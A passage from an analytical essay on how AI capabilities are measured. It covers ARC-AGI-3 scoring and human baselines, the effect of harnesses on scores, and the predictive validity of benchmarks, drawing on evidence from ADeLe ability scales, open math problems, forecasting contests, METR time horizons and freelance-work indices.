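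Squaring can't explain scores this low, though, because the models were failing most levels. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the unsquared score for a completed level is at most five times the squared one. Without squaring, Opus 4.6 would have scored at most 2.5 per cent. Also weighting every level equally could have raised that to about 14 per cent at most, assuming no game has more than ten levels, the most in the public set.

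ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines how AI models fail at the games. It covers 160 recorded attempts by these two newer models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent respectively on the semi-private games. The analysts wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

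The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its sixth step that one action turned the container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they had seen in training. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as a version of the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves acting on that theory.

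The third failure was to win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level depended on pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus never recovered from its mistake. It scored 2.04 per cent for the game. Since the first of the seven levels is worth 1/28 of the total, that score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus was only moderately slower than a typical successful player on a level it had misunderstood, so testers shouldn't infer much from one completed level.

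The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among many others but didn't act on it. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker because its reasoning wasn't available from the official runs, so the analysts had to use a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself. The official set-up may have held both models back. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that a later model did far better on the public games when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

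### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that each game was fully solved by at least two of the about ten members of the public who tried it. Different people could solve different games, so the figure does not mean that the typical person solved them all.

The Foundation tested more than 450 people at a centre in San Francisco. Participants had no instructions, saw each game once, and received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in 342 attempts at the 25 public games, people fully solved the game 145 times (42 per cent). All ten players solved the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35 and 2 of 12 solved sp80. The technical report's claim that people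 "reliably solve" the games is therefore too strong, especially as the private games are harder.

Unfinished games also lower a person's maximum score. For the five public games with exactly ten players, the Foundation lists how many levels each player completed. Those players could have averaged at most 67 per cent under the scoring rules for machines, even if they had never wasted a move. momom2's rough estimate for an average person, 40 to 80 per cent, is consistent with that.

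The two-solver rule also lets in some games that most people can't solve. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would still be a 26 per cent chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it. The designers tried out 414 candidate games, so some of the harder ones probably passed by luck. But the testers may have been able to solve more games than they did. Their unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes out of the 20 allowed, and the $5 bonus gave them a reason to abandon a hard game and try another.

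None of this closes the gap at launch, since even 40 per cent is far above 0.5. How the human figure is defined matters much more when a model scores close to ordinary people, as happened with ARC-AGI-2. Its leaderboard also put people at 100 per cent, because two or more testers had solved each puzzle, at least in part. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average tester solved 53 per cent or less of the puzzles used to score models. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent, which looked like half the human level on the leaderboard but was about level with a typical tester by that estimate. The 98 per cent listed for people on ARC-AGI-1 was instead the score of one person who had tried every private puzzle.

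### Whether skill at small games carries over

One objection to the ARC games is that they are all of one kind. They are small, change only when the player moves, and mostly behave the same way every time. Someone starting an unfamiliar job has to deal with other people, vague aims and consequences that may appear weeks later. The Foundation describes its games as the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which is a reasonable hypothesis about what they share with such work. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that ARC scores predict how well systems perform elsewhere. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet shown this for the original puzzles.

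A system can succeed at one type of new problem and still be narrow. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random numbers and learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, in about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and the winner of the 2020 competition solved the same percentage of the private set. Few systems use data so efficiently, but CompressARC can't hold a conversation or play a game. Chollet's definition of intelligence averages over a wide range of tasks, unlike a score on one kind of puzzle, so CompressARC doesn't count as generally intelligent under it.

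*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of novelty with 70 games made of short strings of text, again with hidden rules and aims. In one, the player must discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. At least one person beat each game at the first attempt, though the players were mostly keen puzzle solvers. The best model in the main comparison, Anthropic's Opus 5, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 when the researchers supplied them, so the difficulty lay mainly in discovering the rules.

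When researchers rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. The same model had scored 0.40 per cent on the official test, so it may have done badly there partly because it had trouble reading the grids. The comparison isn't exact, because the official score comes from private games that are harder than the public ones. The technical report also argues that perception isn't the main obstacle, since models have solved some games from the same grids when given a hand-made strategy.

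Prime Agent, which adds software around Opus 5, had scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. On the 20 hardest text games, it did no better than Opus 5 with a basic set-up. Most systems played each game only once, so the test could have missed a small improvement, but a general improvement at learning unfamiliar games should have been easier to see.

Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it, provided the system can read the display and remember its moves. If the system can't work out a simple game that many untrained people can, it lacks something a generally intelligent system should have. A system that succeeds may have learned to handle small grid games and little else. Testers can reduce that doubt by using several unrelated kinds of problem that the developers don't know about beforehand.

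### Counting moves but not computing

A second objection is that the score ignores how much computing a system uses. Reasoning between moves isn't counted, so a system could build its own simulation of a game and try out thousands of moves in it before making a real one. The technical report's claim that counting actions takes account of data, time, computing and risk together is therefore only partly true, although fewer moves do mean less information gathered from the game and fewer chances to make a serious mistake.

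This omission is consistent with Chollet's definition, which measures how well a system uses information. In his 2019 paper, he mentioned computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that might matter in some settings. For example, a robot handling fragile goods should compute for longer if that prevents a breakage, while a company answering a million routine requests would care far more about the cost of each one.

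The difference became important in September 2026, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a model had passed the human baseline for action efficiency. The run cost about $19,000, or about $345 for each of the 55 games. The human testers tried about nine games in a session and cost less than $20 a game, including the bonus. On ARC-AGI-2, AI had been cheaper than people, since GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle while people earned $5 for each one they solved, plus an attendance fee. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* partly addresses the objection by plotting scores against cost, but according to its notes it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

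## Separating the model from the software around it

GPT-6 Astra set a record on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC Prize also ran the model on the same games with different software around it, and its best score with that software was 37 points lower. This kind of software, called a harness, sends each game screen to the model, carries out the move the model chooses, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. Some harnesses also supply tools, such as a place to run code. A language model can't play a game without a harness, so the score always measures the model and harness together.

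### Three things a score can describe

Testers can measure a model with as little added as possible, a model with the memory and tools its developer normally supplies, or a system somebody built for the test.

Giving every model the same minimal software makes it more likely that differences in score come from the models. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the official scores shouldn't reward "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for these particular games, which was Chollet's complaint about ANALOGY. But it is hard to test a model entirely on its own. The Foundation said at launch that its official scores would use no harness, but some software still had to send the screens and carry the model's replies from one turn to the next. Commercial models also run on their developers' computers, where they could be using tools that testers can't see.

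Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how a system works, its parts may be impossible to separate, and a result for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product people use. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

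The calculator objection is sound if the claim is about mental arithmetic, but weak if it is about how quickly an accountant can finish a tax return, because accountants use calculators. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events, which would become a test of searching if the system could search the internet.

It also matters who made the tool, because a model that builds one during a test shows more ability than a model that starts with one. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

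Systems built for a test show what people can achieve with a given model and budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open model for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents try short runs of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, so the score can't show how much the model contributed.

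Ideas from such systems can later be built into models, so the boundary between a model and its added software can shift. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, grew out of outside experiments with getting GPT-3 to write out its steps.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which the testers can't read, from one move to the next. It also condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

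| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra cost less to run with the adapter at every level. On games that it solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter reduced its token use by 49 per cent (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

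With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline, which represents a typical successful player, on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after learning to win. It now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

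### Memory or reasoning

With the Standard harness, extra thinking raised Astra's score from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum, but with the adapter it made almost no difference. If Astra's main difficulty had been working out the rules, extra thinking should have helped with both harnesses. The rise with the Standard harness is what one would expect if Astra had to work out much of the game again on every turn and did so better with more time.

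OpenAI had already found a likely cause while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The conversation could therefore hold at most about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each, but one level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

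Astra's results with reasoning effort set to "none" are harder to explain. With the Standard harness, it scored twice as high at "none" as at "low", perhaps because it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward. The adapter still added more than 61 points at "none", even though there should have been little hidden reasoning for it to preserve. Much of that gain may have come from better handling of the conversation history. Running the adapter with only one of its two features on would help settle this.

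Memory and intelligence aren't completely separate. Someone who forgot everything overnight could still solve a long problem with a good notebook, but would have to judge each evening what to write down for the next day. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard conditions, and uses them to compare developers' models on the same terms. The 62.7 per cent score is therefore a fair measure of how well Astra manages with notes it has to choose for itself, while the 99.9 per cent score measures how well it plays with the memory its developer designed for it.

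The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. But identical conditions can still favour some models. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so discarding it may hurt their performance more than that of a model that puts most of its thinking into its replies.

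### Newer models with both harnesses

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the highest score before Astra as 30.2 per cent. By late November, several models were close to 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one figure for each model without naming the harness, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports some scores for both model and harness.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
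| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% (harness not stated) | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Fable's higher figure comes from the results page and is presumably an adapter score, since it is so far above the Standard one. If so, the three models are within 3 points of each other with their developers' memory features, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads, but 31 points apart when they rely on their own notes, where Fable leads. Only the Standard scores still distinguish the leading models.

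Progress over time also has to be measured with the same harness. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is a large gain, but smaller than the jump from 7.8 to 99.9 that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found in much of the coverage.

### Software that helps on tasks its authors never saw

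Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. They developed it on three public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation tested it on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On BP35, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

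The Foundation concludes that a harness's success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. TR87 is an odd example of this. It wasn't one of the three development games, so the harness seems to have worked on an unfamiliar game. BP35 is also one of the hardest public games for people. The two results are better evidence that one or two games can't show how useful a harness is in general.

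A more informative test would freeze the harness, then run the same model with and without it on three sets of tasks: those used to develop the harness, new ones of the same kind, and some of a different kind. Suppose the harness raises the model's score from 10 to 90 per cent on the games used in development and from 10 to 30 per cent on new games, but leaves it at 40 per cent on office work. If the two sets of games are equally hard, 60 of the 80 points gained on the first set depended on knowing those games. The other 20 reflect something useful for games of that kind, and nothing in these results suggests a broader ability.

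The Provider Adapter does fairly well by this standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the two changed settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. The semi-private games were also held back from developers, so nobody should have been able to adjust the settings to suit them.

The evidence is weaker for Schema, a harness that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan its moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3 with the official harness and 38.3 with OpenAI's settings. They didn't change the model, so the result shows that a harness can add a great deal. But the games were public, and the team reran, at a higher effort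 setting, every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the total.

Schema's method is general enough that it might work elsewhere, but this needs to be tested on hidden games and other tasks. Prime Agent succeeded on the same public games but showed no clear advantage on DiG-bench. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* requires entries to be general purpose, but most of its ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported results on public games.

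This test applies only to the added software. If a developer trained the model itself on thousands of similar games, it could score high with any harness.

### Fair conditions for people and machines

Comparing people and machines fairly means giving them the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. The people who tested the ARC games had no code interpreter or scratch pad, as ARC Prize points out, so Astra's results in PRO-LONG aren't comparable with theirs.

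The other two harnesses don't quite match the human conditions either. People could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. With the Standard harness, the model could do this only if it had written its thoughts down. But the written notes also gave Astra an advantage over people. In one game it recorded the turn number, its exact position, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing. Few people could remember many such details. The adapter is closer to human memory because it preserves a continuous train of thought, but the model can also use its hidden reasoning as a scratch pad.

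These choices can change the conclusion. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored little more than a quarter of that human average with the official harness and about four-fifths of it with OpenAI's settings. Giving a second group of people pencil and paper would reduce the uncertainty by showing how much notes help.

The fairest conditions depend on the claim.

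| Claim about the machine | Conditions for the machine | Conditions for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It learns new games in as few moves as people. | Continuous memory, no code tools | Ordinary memory, with a notepad if the machine can write notes |
| It can continue a task from its own notes. | Standard harness | Returning to a game they have forgotten, with only their notes |
| It does a job as well as an employee. | The product as sold, with all its tools | Experienced staff with their usual tools |
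| A company can automate a task at a reasonable cost. | A system built for the task, including the cost of building it | The company's current method, including wages and training |

Astra's efficiency on 96 per cent of levels is good evidence for the first claim in small grid games, though the hidden scratch pad leaves some doubt. It is weak evidence for the third claim, because the comparison was with members of the public playing a game for the first time, without the experience or tools they would have at work.

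## Checking performance outside the benchmark

An employer who reads that GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did will want to know whether it can also learn an unfamiliar job. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a test's scores predict performance on something else. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks do better in their courses. If a benchmark score reflects general ability, it should predict success on tasks the system hasn't tried yet, including some that look nothing like the benchmark.

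A total score can poorly predict how a model does on a particular kind of task because it averages over different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest total on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from the research group Epoch AI, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so a software company that chose by the total would have picked the model that scored lower on that work.

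### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe tasks and systems on the same set of scales, so that anyone can compare what a task needs with what a system has. Their method is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, and works as follows:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need.
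2. The system under test answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers work out its success rate at every level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher.
3. They fit a curve to those success rates. The system's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.
4. To predict the result on a new question, they rate its demands and compare them with the system's abilities.

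Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the questions, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One of the models, Llama-3.1-405B, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would have fallen below 40, but the model's success rate at each level would not have changed, so its ability would still have been 4.3. Ability in this sense therefore depends less than an average score does on which questions the testers included.

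Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with a system whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The names of the scales in this table are invented.

| Scale | System's ability | Question's demand | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific knowledge | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 1 | +3 |
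| Understanding other people | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The system will probably fail, because the question demands much more logical reasoning than the system can do. On the standard curve for ability tests, with demand in place of difficulty, a shortfall of 2 gives a 12 per cent chance of success. Lowering the question's reasoning demand to 1 would raise that to 73 per cent. Comparing averages would have wrongly predicted success, since the system's average ability (2.25) is well above the question's average demand (1.25).

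### How accurate the predictions are

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues replaced this simple comparison with a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. They trained one forest for each model, using the ratings of questions the model had already answered and a rating of how easy each question was to answer by guessing. They then measured how well the forest distinguished successes from failures using the AUROC, which is the chance that the forest gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

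| Questions to predict | AUROC | Typical error in the stated probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

Predicting success from a model's average score alone would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same predicted chance of success. A language model trained to predict success from the questions' text did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks, which suggests that it had relied partly on features specific to its training tasks.

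These predictions are good, but they are weakest where people most need them. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and today's leading models are far stronger than o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop mainly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. Their new benchmarks also consisted of text questions with known answers, so 0.75 is probably too high for a task such as running a project. Some of the predictions' accuracy comes from a question's length, rarity and how easy it is to guess, which are not abilities of the model.

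Accurate prediction from 18 separate abilities also wouldn't prove that one general ability underlies them. It would show that the abilities apply beyond the questions used to measure them, a standard most benchmark scores have never been held to.

### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are a harder test because they have no published solutions to memorise. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than the total resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

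The largest batch came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. The company later withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt, so the results can't be due mainly to an elaborate harness.

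One exception to OpenAI's usual procedure was a result about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The undecided zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis (RH) is that they all lie on its centre line. The model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called this a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

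Some problems listed as open have already been solved. On Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier. A model could get credit for solving such a problem by finding a forgotten paper. That can't explain the results on famous problems, because specialists know the literature on those thoroughly.

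The models used methods they had learned from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his, and two papers that build on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also apply known techniques in unexpected places, so the use of known methods is no reason to discount the proofs. But it does make the proofs better evidence of powerful reasoning with enormous knowledge than of the efficient learning that unfamiliar games test.

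Djbinder found no support for another possible explanation, that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Comparing machines with people on open problems alone would still be unfair, because these are problems that people have failed to solve, so human mathematicians start with a score of zero. A machine with different strengths would solve some of them and look superhuman, even if it were no better than human mathematicians overall. This probably doesn't explain all of the recent results, given their number and importance, but a fair comparison would also need new problems that neither side had tried.

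### Questions about the future

Forecasting contests protect against recall in a different way, because the answers don't exist until after the forecasts are in. They also require a wider range of knowledge than mathematics, since the questions cover subjects such as how many cars a company will deliver or whether it will file to sell shares.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of bots, AI systems that forecast without human help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

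| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to think the professionals were better, though a contest of this size could miss a modest difference.

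The bots did less well individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bot team also included only the best performers from a large field. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best systems came close to parity, not AI forecasters in general. In the spring contest, Metaculus formed the team from the ten highest-finishing bots, and a bot can finish high partly through luck.

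A second comparison shows how a forecaster can score well without much insight. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that of 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 had done worse than the market price and none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest to doing so. Parity on these questions may mean only that both the AI systems and the superforecasters have learned to stay near the price. This objection doesn't apply to questions without a market, and it applies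 equally to the superforecasters.

Forecasting and mathematics may draw on some of the same abilities. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because the models seemed unable to produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville cites the models' solutions to open mathematical problems as a reason for dropping that doubt. The forecasting results then supported the change of mind. Predictive validity should work this way, but one success in hindsight is much weaker evidence than a systematic test.

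### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half.

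A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent is usually several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

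By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

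A week-long horizon represents less than a week of work by an employee who knows the project, because METR's professionals come to each task without background, as a new hire would, and so take longer. The main tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and automatically gradable. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the whole piece of work rather than only whether it passes automatic checks.

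The November update therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Good tests are hard to invent, so how poor this result is depends partly on how often the staff would find a person's design useful.

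Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete with OpenAI's and Google's own data on the tasks their systems complete at work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A benchmark estimate of 33 hours would therefore correspond to one-hour tasks at OpenAI. Naam had to infer the benchmark estimates from the models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even if they are several times too high, a manager who planned by the benchmark figure would greatly overestimate the length of tasks the systems could reliably complete.

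### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety explains that human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

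Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, or from about 6 of the 240 projects to about 39. With that many projects, the July figure has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so the improvement is far too large to be luck. Agents still failed to match the professional on about five projects out of six. Some of those failures may come from trouble with images, sound and specialised software rather than poor reasoning.

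Even a high score on the index would not show that an AI system can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, notice that the brief is mistaken, or decide which of several projects deserves attention.

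In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index, so a top score on the index did not guarantee acceptable work on these tasks.

Field trials measure how much AI helps the people who use it. In a good trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks workers may do with AI, then compare the time taken and the quality of the results. Without random assignment, someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions analysing transcripts of coding agents' work, which can cover far more tasks than a trial but needs that kind of estimate. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might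 be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

A large productivity gain matters to the economy, but it is weak evidence of general intelligence. Spreadsheets made accountants much faster without being intelligent, and an AI system that did only the routine half of a job could double a worker's output. Conversely, a capable system might save little time if workers had to check everything it did.

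### Slow adoption or limited ability

On one reading of this evidence, the proofs and forecasts show that the best systems already have broad ability, and the effects elsewhere are modest because companies have been slow to make use of that ability. Offices have to reorganise their work, connect systems to their files, settle who is responsible for mistakes and persuade staff to change their habits.

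The competing explanation is that AI systems are strong mainly where a program can check the answer. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when success is quick and easy to establish. They can check whether a proof is valid or software passes its tests, but nobody can quickly and reliably grade a choice of research direction.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept part of each. They expect AI to transform society at a pace set by human and organisational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

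Slow adoption can't explain that rejection, because the researchers gave the agents the task directly and no company had to reorganise first. Agents were also given the work directly in Epoch's office tasks, METR's test-design task and the Remote Labor Index. Slow adoption is a good explanation for small effects on productivity, but a poor one for failing an assigned task. Missing background could still account for some of the failures, because employees know many things about their office that nobody thinks to put in a prompt.

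*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI progress is not strictly limited to checkable tasks. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found steady improvement across a broad range of tasks. There was little sign of ability jumping on some tasks while standing still on others, as it should have if AI were improving only in a few areas. However, the study only included tasks that a language model could attempt in text, which leaves out much of what makes jobs messy.

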